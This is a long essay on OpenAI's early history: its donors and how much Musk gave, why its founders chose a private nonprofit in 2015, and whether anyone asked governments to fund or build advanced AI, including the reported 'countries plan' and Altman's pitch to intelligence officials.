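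In 2018, OpenAI raised less than a third of its fundraising target from new promises. Altman testified that it had aimed to raise $100 million that year and got just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a report from the trial by The Verge. But OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a set of notes to its tax return, explains that $20 million of this was a gift that an unnamed donor had promised in 2017. The audited accounts recorded only the new money, about $30 million, as revenue for the year.

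Several founding donors gave little or nothing that outsiders can trace. TechCrunch found that YC Research never gave any money and found no record of a gift from Thiel. Amazon and Microsoft together donated at least $800,000 in cloud services. Infosys confirmed a gift but would not disclose its size. In October 2015, Altman expected to "have locked down" Bill Gates within a week, according to Field's description of an email, but Gates was not among the donors OpenAI announced two months later.

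### What Musk gave

Musk has given several figures for his contributions to OpenAI. In March 2023 he wrote that he had donated about $100 million, and eight weeks later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. Eslinger's *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (January 2026) put the donations in dispute in the lawsuit at $45 million. On the witness stand, Musk agreed that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars (The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026). When the judge told him to answer the question, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million" (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

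The $38 million also appears in a court order that FindLaw reproduces. According to the order, Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. His last quarterly gift was in May 2017. If he made three of these gifts in 2016 and two in 2017, they would come to $25 million, or $37.7 million with the rent. He also gave OpenAI about $260,000 worth of Tesla cars and upgrades, which went to employees as pay and would bring the total to almost exactly $38 million. A third of that was rent, which he kept paying for more than three years after the quarterly gifts stopped.

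This agrees with OpenAI's statement that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. If the others gave more than $90 million of the $133.2 million, Musk gave at most about $43 million. If he gave $38 million, the others gave about $95 million.

In 2023, TechCrunch could trace only around $15 million to Musk, because much of his money went through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once and later suggests which charities should receive the money. The charity's records then show the fund's name. TechCrunch subtracted every gift it could attribute to somebody else and concluded that Musk could not have given more than $57.4 million. The court record has since supplied most of the missing information by naming Fidelity and Vanguard as the managers of the funds he used.

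Musk paid 29% of all the contributions to OpenAI's nonprofit and about 4% of the pledge he had offered to complete. He could certainly have afforded to pay more. In August 2017, during talks over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him he was holding back the next $5 million and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes. Musk says he stopped paying because he had lost confidence in the other founders, while OpenAI's leaders say he withheld the money during a negotiation. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

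### Did Karnofsky offer more?

On 22 September 2017, two days after the talks collapsed, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, emailed him a summary of Altman's views (trial exhibit 159). Altman had told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million as a possible figure, but Zilis added that Karnofsky had not made a firm commitment.

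This is Zilis's account of what Altman said about a conversation with Karnofsky, and it is weak evidence of an offer. Altman was telling Musk's side that he was happy to keep the nonprofit, and the prospect of a rich donor made that position more attractive. But Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and could have contradicted him. The story also fits what Open Philanthropy had published six months earlier about wanting a say in OpenAI's governance.

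No gift of that size reached the nonprofit, although OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit at the start of 2018 and there was some time to make one. The payments TechCrunch traced to Open Philanthropy are the three $10 million instalments that Open Philanthropy had promised in March 2017. Karnofsky may never have made a firm offer, or he may have wanted a guarantee about the nonprofit that OpenAI's leaders were unwilling to give. A gift of $100 million would have covered almost twice OpenAI's 2018 spending.

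### DeepMind's bills

DeepMind's costs are public because the British company that runs it files accounts with Companies House. In 2016 the company spent about £105 million (roughly $140 million) on staff and related costs alone. Its total expenses in 2017 were about $440 million. In 2018 it lost £470 million after receiving £103 million from other Alphabet companies for its services, which implies it spent around £570 million ($760 million). DeepMind spent about fifteen times as much as OpenAI in both 2017 and 2018.

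DeepMind's accounts need careful reading because its only significant customer was its owner, Google, and they may not reflect what it cost Google to supply the computers. Staff costs are easier to compare. DeepMind spent about £400 million on staff in 2018. OpenAI spent $15.4 million on its 113 employees that year, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a summary of OpenAI's tax return. OpenAI's largest expense was cloud computing.

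All the grants in the table, every contribution that OpenAI's nonprofit received, and the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute in 2018 add up to a little over $210 million. DeepMind spent twice that in 2017. DeepMind reported in its 2019 accounts that Alphabet had written off a £1.1 billion loan to it, about ten times what OpenAI's nonprofit ever raised from donors.

### What donors could have afforded

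Donors left some inexpensive projects unfunded. Russell's centre at its full planned size would have cost Open Philanthropy about $6 million a year more than it gave. The funder had the money, and within seven months it promised OpenAI $10 million a year. But Karnofsky had reasons to start small, since few researchers knew the subject and his staff had little time to assess grants.

One or two million dollars a year might have paid for a few lawyers and policy specialists in Washington, enough to draft a bill for Altman's agency or a plan for a national laboratory. No grant in the table had this as its stated purpose. US law was part of the difficulty, because a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. But a foundation may pay for impartial policy analysis, and individuals such as Musk are free to hire lobbyists. OpenAI reported no lobbying on its 2018 tax return. Most donors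 chose not to fund this work, either because they doubted that regulation was wise yet or because they preferred to fund research.

A laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have been much harder to fund, but not impossible. Musk and Moskovitz each had a fortune of more than $10 billion in 2017. Either could have paid $440 million a year for several years, but he would have had to sell a large part of his shares. Selling would have weakened Musk's control of Tesla or SpaceX, and Moskovitz was also giving to global health and other causes. Reid Hoffman's foundation fairly clearly preferred investing to donating. Going by TechCrunch's figures, it gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $11 million in all, then put $50 million into the for-profit venture in 2018. Unlike a donation, a successful investment returns money that a charitable foundation can use for its other work.

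By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and hardly any donor could have sustained that. The Gates Foundation, the largest in the United States, gave away nearly $5 billion in 2017 across all its causes. Governments routinely spent on this scale. The US National Science Foundation had a budget of about $7.5 billion that year, and CERN's member states paid more than a billion Swiss francs a year for a single laboratory.

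## Why did OpenAI's founders start a private nonprofit in 2015?

In the emails that have become public, Altman first suggested an AI lab to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

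With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. People will develop AGI whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. It matters a great deal who develops it first.
3. A group that Altman and Musk assembled could get there before Google, and would handle the result better.
4. A private organisation is the right home for that group.

Altman asserted that nobody could stop AI and implied that it mattered who developed it first. It follows that he and Musk should start a lab. But he hardly argued, here or in the later emails, that their group would do better than others or that the lab should be private.

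### How well the argument holds up

Altman gave no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable, though Bostrom and others who worried about AI thought much the same. The claim is hard to dispute over the next hundred years, because many countries have capable researchers and computers keep getting cheaper. But a government can delay a technology, or attach conditions to it, without stopping it for good. Altman must have believed this too, since he had called for regulation three months earlier and promised in the same email to support it. Very few groups were trying to build AGI in May 2015, so restraining them would have been easier then than at any time since.

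Even if AGI was inevitable, a second well-funded laboratory was likely to bring it sooner, if only by making Google hurry. Anyone who thought safety research was behind had a reason to want more time. The founders did not discuss this drawback in the 2015 emails now public. They wanted to move quickly, and in February 2016 Musk told the others to give the organisation "a high sense of urgency".

The belief that being first matters was fairly common among people who took AGI seriously. Stuart Russell still held it in 2026, when he testified as an expert for Musk that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). In his plan of 24 June 2015, Altman wrote that the laboratory's mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual ...". He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

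That mission contains a tension. If the first AGI gives its owner a decisive lead, other people will share in the power only if the owner lets them, but who is first matters much less if many roughly equal systems would keep one another in check. The founders seem to have partly believed both. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a biography of Musk on a dinner at which they compared a few AI systems controlled by big corporations with many independent ones, and decided that many competing systems would be safer. The two beliefs are compatible if the plan is to build AGI first and then share the power, but then everyone else has to trust whoever builds it.

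Musk had a personal reason for distrusting Google. He testified that OpenAI would not have existed if Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who prefers humans to digital forms of life (Courthouse News, *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026).

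The quarrel may have happened too late to support this account. Walter Isaacson's biography puts it in 2013, but the New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. By then Musk had answered Altman's June plan with "Agree on all". If the later date is right, the insult may have strengthened Musk's commitment, but it did not prompt the plan. Musk has also described many late-night arguments with Page about AI safety, so he may be remembering several of them as one.

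Even if Musk was right about Page, that would not show that he and Altman would do better. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had made Google promise an ethics board before he sold the company to it, so he evidently shared some of their worries. Wang reports that Altman told the court he had almost not started OpenAI because Google's lead made catching up look hopeless. The founders' trust in one another did not last long. In September 2017, according to Field, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

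Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project is an odd argument for a private laboratory, because the US Army ran that project and Congress paid for it. He wanted a similarly ambitious project, but with a startup investor in the government's role. No one in the 2015 emails released so far considers a government or a university as the host, even to reject it. Brockman listed a "government project" as a possible later stage, but only in July 2017.

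The founders may have talked in person about basing the lab at a public institution. But Altman wrote in the emails about premises, pay, governance and publicity in some detail, and he would probably have mentioned a serious approach to a university or government agency. He had practical reasons to go ahead privately. YC could supply a building, lawyers and shares, and he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He and Musk could also move much faster than any public body would have. These are plausible reasons for choosing a private laboratory, but the founders did not give them as reasons in the emails.

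### From five governors to an independent charity

In the June plan, Altman proposed five people to govern the laboratory: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman wrote that "the 5 of us would decide" where it was not obvious what that meant. All five had made their careers in the American technology industry, and Altman did not propose that anyone outside the group appoint or remove them.

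Sam Altman wanted someone else to run the team, and thought that person probably should not sit on the governing board. The researchers would get a competitive salary and Y Combinator shares, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. He expected this to remove some of the conflict of interest.

Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, later wrote on his blog that in August OpenAI was still "just an idea articulated over a dinner". He, Sutskever and a handful of others had come to the dinner with their own ideas, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman and Altman then started recruiting.

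Governance came up again in October, when Altman asked Musk for money. He proposed a Safety Board that would start with the two of them and perhaps add three more members within a year. It would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. According to Field, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

By 20 November Altman had a more definite plan, for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

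Musk disliked the plan. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC and questioned its legal form, writing, in an email that OpenAI published, that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corporation is the ordinary American company, which can sell stock to investors. Musk objected that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". In June, Altman had seen the same arrangement as an advantage. A researcher with YC shares gets richer when YC's startups do well, regardless of what happens in the laboratory. That removes a motive to sell a dangerous system too early, but also a motive to work hard on a good one. Musk seems to have cared more about the second effect.

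Musk changed his mind within days. After a call with Brockman, probably on 22 November, he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity and nothing else. It would still try to earn more than it spent, and would keep any surplus as reserves. He proposed the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field, who summarises the email, mentions no reason for dropping the company. Independence from YC met one of Musk's objections, and cash bonuses that staff could convert into YC or SpaceX stock partly met the other. Donors to a charity also get a tax deduction. Ortutay reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court about the deductions and his suggestion of an ordinary company, he complained that the questions were "designed to trick me".

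Being a nonprofit also helped with hiring. Brockman wrote on 22 November that he hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. On 8 December, while Brockman and Altman were drafting the announcement, Musk wrote that its whole point was "to attract top talent". The founders could offer a cause but could not match Google's pay. According to Wang, Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. He told Musk that the team was in high spirits and that they were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

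This doesn't mean the founders were insincere, since a cause attracts people only if they believe in it. But the nonprofit was most useful when the founders mainly lacked good researchers, and would be much less useful once they also needed billions of dollars for hardware.

According to the purpose clause in its original certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, OpenAI existed "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause, as quoted in a court motion by OpenAI's lawyers (OpenAI, 2025), does not mention AGI or safety. The better-known purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", comes from an amended certificate of April 2020. Field attributes that wording to the 2015 document, probably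 by mistake. The difference matters in a dispute about the founding mission because the original clause would have covered almost any AI research that the public could use.

The public announcement on 11 December was more ambitious. The founders wrote, in text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, that it would be important to have a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk became co-chairs, and were the only two of the five governors in the June plan who took up the role.

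Others praised OpenAI's independence. In *Inside OpenAI*, the journalist Fan (2015) thought it could take the moral high ground because it did not have to answer to industry or academia. Reid Hoffman, a founding donor, described it in his undated essay *OpenAI and AI Futures* as combining the liberty of academia with the resources of a corporation.

An independent nonprofit has no shareholders and is not part of a university or government, so it answers mainly to its own board. US charity law stops the directors from distributing profits but leaves them wide freedom to decide what benefits humanity. The main outside check is a state attorney general. Donors have limited power. OpenAI argued in its motion that even Musk had no right to enforce the charity's purpose in court, because he had given up control of his money by donating through intermediaries, but the judge let his claim go to trial.

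### The argument against openness

In a *Wired* interview at the time of the launch, Musk justified the plan by saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible" to have it (quoted in Greenspun).

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his objection to open release on 17 December 2015. He imagined two designers, a careful one who wants to know how to control a superintelligence before switching it on and a careless one who doesn't. If the designs are public, the careless designer can take the careful one's work and run it at once. He argued that open release therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon a superintelligence is switched on. Alexander conceded that openness would protect well against monopoly if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he thought it was more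 likely to improve quickly and be hard to control.

Similar reasoning counts against starting a second laboratory, even a secretive one. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test its system, but one with a rival close behind might lose the race if it stops.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the released copy omits, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He restated the objection fairly: if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware.

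Sutskever did not try to rebut this. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

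So Sutskever accepted Alexander's point for the period in which it mattered most. The founders had never planned to publish everything. In June Altman had expected a continuing discussion about what to release, and he later proposed the Safety Board and the rule on the board's consent. The certificate also contained the words "when applicable". But the announcement gave readers little idea that openness might be temporary. Brockman was franker in March 2016, when he drafted an answer to a fact-checker for *Wired*. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, since it could be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

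Sutskever's email contains no answer to the worry about a second competitor. Publishing less would not slow a race with DeepMind, and it would make it harder for outsiders to see how careful either laboratory was. The founders could reply that Google was already racing and that they would be more responsible. This reply is reasonable only if they were more responsible, which they had assumed from the beginning.

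### What the founders said in court

Musk testified in 2026 that the legal form had been his own decision, saying "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," according to Quartz. This is partly true. Altman had suggested a nonprofit in his first email, and six months later Musk proposed an ordinary company before settling on a charity. But Musk did come to think the charity was right. In a July 2017 message that OpenAI published, Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on" but might not be any longer.

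Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit by December 2016. Field reports that he wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI had less sense of urgency. He was judging the legal form by whether it would help OpenAI catch up. This gives some support to OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who told the jury that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

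However, Musk wanted to win partly because he feared what would happen if he lost. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if the company won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fear and rivalry both gave him a reason to start a competitor in 2015, and the emails do not show which was stronger.

Altman, by contrast, testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of any single person's hands, "no matter how good their intents are" (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *What did Sam Altman say at the Elon Musk OpenAI trial*). He was speaking about Musk, but Musk had said almost the same thing in an April 2016 email to an aide. He wrote that the power of AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." They agree on this founding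 motive, and each accuses the other of betraying it. Desmarais also writes that both men were competing to be chief executive in 2015, but in the emails that contest takes place in 2017.

Brockman told the court that the work was "about humanity as a whole". Under questioning by Musk's lawyer, he admitted that he had never given the $100,000 he pledged in a 2015 email to attract other donors, and that his stake in OpenAI was now worth $30 billion, as TechCentral.ie reports. The stake is weak evidence about his motives in 2015, because the founders were then setting up a charity with no shares, but it gives him a strong reason to remember the charitable structure as a minor part of the plan.

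The witnesses disagreed most sharply about whether the nonprofit was part of the founders' agreement or only a means to an end. Musk said his co-founders had broken a promise to keep it. According to Wang, Sutskever testified that they had never made such a promise, and that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". Piedmont Exedra reports that Altman also denied that he or the others had promised Musk not to pursue a for-profit subsidiary.

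No promise to remain a nonprofit forever has turned up in the documents from 2015, and Musk probably wouldn't have demanded one, since he had suggested an ordinary company three weeks before the launch. But the founders used the nonprofit structure to win people over. In the announcement, they admitted that the outcome was uncertain but wrote, "we believe the goal and the structure are right". A researcher who took a pay cut to join that month could reasonably have thought the structure was part of the offer.

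## Did anyone ask a government to build or pay for advanced AI?

In 2017, Altman privately asked US intelligence officials for public money, telling them OpenAI needed billions of dollars, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Brockman and Sutskever also discussed raising money from several governments at once, but they are not known to have approached any. No written proposal, grant application or official refusal is known from these years.

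### The last of three stages

At 3:34 in the morning on 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. That afternoon he listed the stages he thought OpenAI had to go through:

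1. A nonprofit doing AI research, through the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018.
3. "Government project (when: ??)"

OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 but blacked out the text below the list, where Brockman may have explained what he meant by the last stage. In its summary of the email, OpenAI mentioned only the for-profit.

Brockman may have meant a government takeover, a large contract, or a merger with a national laboratory, each of which would have put different people in charge. He evidently did not think a private lab would keep the work to the end. But the government project had no date, while the company was five months away. He also placed government involvement after the fundraising and the hardware. By then OpenAI would have had something valuable to hand over, and its leaders could largely have chosen when to do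 so.

The founders' forecasts left little time for that. Nine days earlier, Sutskever had written that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected to find the algorithm within two to four more years, and thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion in all. On that schedule, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025. US federal agencies start preparing a budget about eighteen months before the financial year begins, and a new laboratory takes years to build. Anyone who believed Sutskever and wanted a government project needed to start asking for one in 2017.

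Musk answered within a minute that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss at the weekend. He did not mention the government, and the negotiations over the next two months were about a company.

Yet his worry about China was a fairly good argument for involving a state. OpenAI had 55 employees and could hardly have kept out a foreign intelligence service. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Musk and Brockman saw the same danger but took it as a reason to raise private capital.

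### Altman and the intelligence officials

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, in April 2026. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, reports that beginning in 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When the officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that he promised evidence but never supplied it.

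One official told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." In the two summaries, Kanchwala reports that intelligence officials found no evidence of such a project, while Landymore attributes that conclusion to one official who had looked into the claim. Neither names the officials or says which agency they worked for.

China had published a national AI plan that July, but it dealt with industry, farming, security and surveillance, and was not a secret crash programme to build AGI. If Altman spoke to the officials after the plan came out, he may have been exaggerating it. He may also have believed a rumour.

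This was a build request because Altman wanted the state to pay for advanced AI. If the government had agreed, OpenAI would have changed more than he may have intended. Even $1 billion a year would have been thirty times what donors gave the nonprofit in 2017. OpenAI would have become a privately managed laboratory funded mainly by the public, rather like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Neither summary includes what Altman offered in return, such as board seats, ownership or a right to inspect the work, and no government would have paid that much without settling those terms.

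He was also asking intelligence officials for something they had no power to grant. They can pass on a warning, and their research agency, IARPA, pays outside scientists, but only Congress can provide billions of dollars for something new. The timing was also poor, because the Trump administration had proposed in May 2017 to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 11%.

The original Manhattan Project started with a much smaller request than Altman's. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money for experiments. As evidence of German interest, he mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, which officials could check.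 The government first spent $6,000, and the Army took over only in 1942. Altman reportedly began by asking for billions of dollars, based on a claim that nobody could verify. If the official's account is right, Altman may have made the next warning about AGI harder to believe.

### The countries plan

In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body on safety, to prevent an arms race over AI. According to the New Yorker passage quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Brockman instead suggested that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. People at OpenAI called this the "countries plan". Hedley paraphrased Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

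Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both choose selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. This could apply to two rival states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that funding OpenAI costs a state 1, that having AGI when the rival lacks it is worth 3, and that lacking it when the rival has it is worth -3. If both states pay, both get access and neither gains an advantage.

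| | State B pays | State B declines |
|---|---|---|
| State A pays | A: −1, B: −1 | A: 2, B: −3 |
| State A declines | A: −3, B: 2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

State A does better by paying than by declining, whether B pays (−1 rather than −3) or declines (2 rather than 0). The same is true of B, so both pay and each loses 1, though neither would have lost anything if both had declined. Only OpenAI gains. This explains Clark's other remark, that the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

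An auction with a single winner would exploit the same fear. With these numbers, State A would pay up to 3 for AGI if nobody else could buy it, but up to 6 if B would otherwise get it. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the economists Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti showed more generally that a seller in this position can collect money even from buyers who receive nothing. If the harm to the losers is large enough compared with the value to the winner, the seller earns most by keeping the weapon and charging every buyer for not selling it.

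The plan could work only if governments believed that OpenAI would have AGI. OpenAI's best-known achievement in 2017 was a program that beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, which probably would not have frightened governments into paying. The plan would have been more dangerous if it had succeeded, because OpenAI would have convinced several nuclear powers that the first to own this technology would dominate the rest.

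The story was already circulating in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" about an old plan for a bidding war (Al-Sibai, *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*). Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI years after the discussions, so he was repeating what colleagues had told him.

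The journalist Kevin Roose published a fuller version in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), citing his article, reported that the plan concerned access to OpenAI's future AGI for the United States, China and Russia. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary by 龙, reported that five people described the plan to Roose. In their account, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI mattered so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it.

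This reasoning fits Brockman's July email. He already expected the work to end as a government project, and the countries plan would have made governments pay in advance. The same reasoning helps explain why he ranked a state project last. He seems to have seen the state as the eventual owner of AGI, and possibly as a customer, but not as the builder.

In December 2017, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the plan in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other leaders. He thought it would make an arms race worse, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

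Accounts differ on how the plan ended. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's leaders dropped it after employees talked about quitting, which Landymore dates to some months after Brockman proposed it. The Chinese summary says they shelved it because Microsoft invested. Microsoft did not invest until 2019, more than a year after Amodei's email, so both accounts can be true only if the plan was still under consideration after employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the threat of resignations always mattered more to Altman than the argument that a plan might cause a war between great powers.

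OpenAI called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous". It said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas about frameworks for cooperation between nations. It later told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaborative project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

Some of the witnesses against OpenAI have reasons to be harsh. Clark and Amodei left to found Anthropic, its main competitor, and Hedley later helped organise a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring as a business. But Amodei wrote his email three years before he left, and Farrow and Marantz said they had reviewed documents from the time. OpenAI also concedes that its leaders discussed bringing in several governments. The main dispute is whether the leaders wanted cooperation or money, and they may have wanted both.

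In its denial, OpenAI says it considered an international collaborative project while it was still a small charity. Such a project would have resembled the CERN for AI that Hassabis later said he wanted. OpenAI is not known to have taken the idea to a government, a scientific academy or the United Nations.

Part of Hedley's idea may have survived in OpenAI's April 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This would be cooperation between laboratories, with no international body to decide when the conditions are met.

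### Brockman before Congress

Brockman testified to Congress twice in these years and could have openly asked the government to build advanced AI on either occasion. At the Senate hearing in November 2016, the witnesses supported public funding for AI research in general. Brockman is not known to have requested funding for OpenAI or suggested that the government start its own laboratory. Gifts from Musk and Altman account for all the contributions on OpenAI's 2016 tax return, so it does not appear to have had a federal grant at that point.

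He had a better opportunity on 26 June 2018, when he appeared before two subcommittees of the House science committee. One of them covered energy, including the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Less than three weeks earlier, the department had unveiled Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with more than 27,000 GPUs, which were among the fastest then available. Sutskever had asked Musk for less than a fifth as many the year before.

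The department holds annual competitions for time on its largest machines. Companies may enter, and outside researchers are not charged if they publish their results. OpenAI still published most of its research, and cloud computing was its largest expense. Time on Summit would have been a modest, specific request that officials could have granted without a new law. OpenAI would have had to wait for the yearly round, a drawback for a laboratory that wanted to move quickly. But Brockman is not known to have suggested this to the members or to have asked them for money.

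### Public requests from other researchers

Researchers who were less worried about catastrophe asked governments more openly to build advanced AI. On 29 July 2017, eight days after Brockman's email, the psychologist Gary Marcus called in the New York Times for an international AI project modelled on CERN. Marcus, who had recently sold an AI startup to Uber, thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on them. He suggested teaching machines to read, which might help doctors keep up with medical research, and he wanted the results to be a public good.

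In June 2018 several hundred European researchers made a similar appeal under the name CLAIRE. They wanted a network of laboratories with a large central hub, and they too cited CERN. They were mainly concerned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The European Commission later paid for networks of existing laboratories but did not build the hub.

These researchers published proposals for a public institution under their own names and asked governments to pay for it, which OpenAI's founders are not known to have done. Neither proposal produced a European or worldwide laboratory for advanced AI, so a public request from OpenAI might well have failed too. But Marcus was one person with a newspaper column, while OpenAI had famous backers and a team of leading researchers it could have offered to a public project.

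### What Altman has said since

Altman has since said that in a well-functioning society, a government would run a project like OpenAI. In November 2025 he wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, but that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure. In early 2026 he wrote on X that it had long seemed to him that building AGI might be better as a government project, though he did not think this likely.

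His early remarks only partly support this. He compared his idea to the Manhattan Project in his first email to Musk. But in a 2015 interview alongside Musk, he defended sharing AI widely by asking how anyone could decide whether its sole owner should be "Google or the U.S. government or the Chinese government or ISIS", according to OccupySF's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*, a reposted article. A year later he told the New Yorker that he loved his country but that there were some things OpenAI would never do with the Department of Defense. In those years he seems to have distrusted a government monopoly on AGI about as much as a corporate one.

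Altman may have been sincere both times, since a person can prefer a public project and still think the existing government would run it badly. His actions in 2017 are harder to reconcile with his later regret. If he believed in a government project, he could have asked Congress to found one and offered to help staff it. Instead, he reportedly asked in private for public money for the laboratory he already co-chaired, so no one else could take up the idea and propose a different institution to host it.

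A request eventually came from within the government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China. Altman had reportedly made the same argument to intelligence officials seven years earlier. But by 2024 OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft and no longer needed the government to get started.

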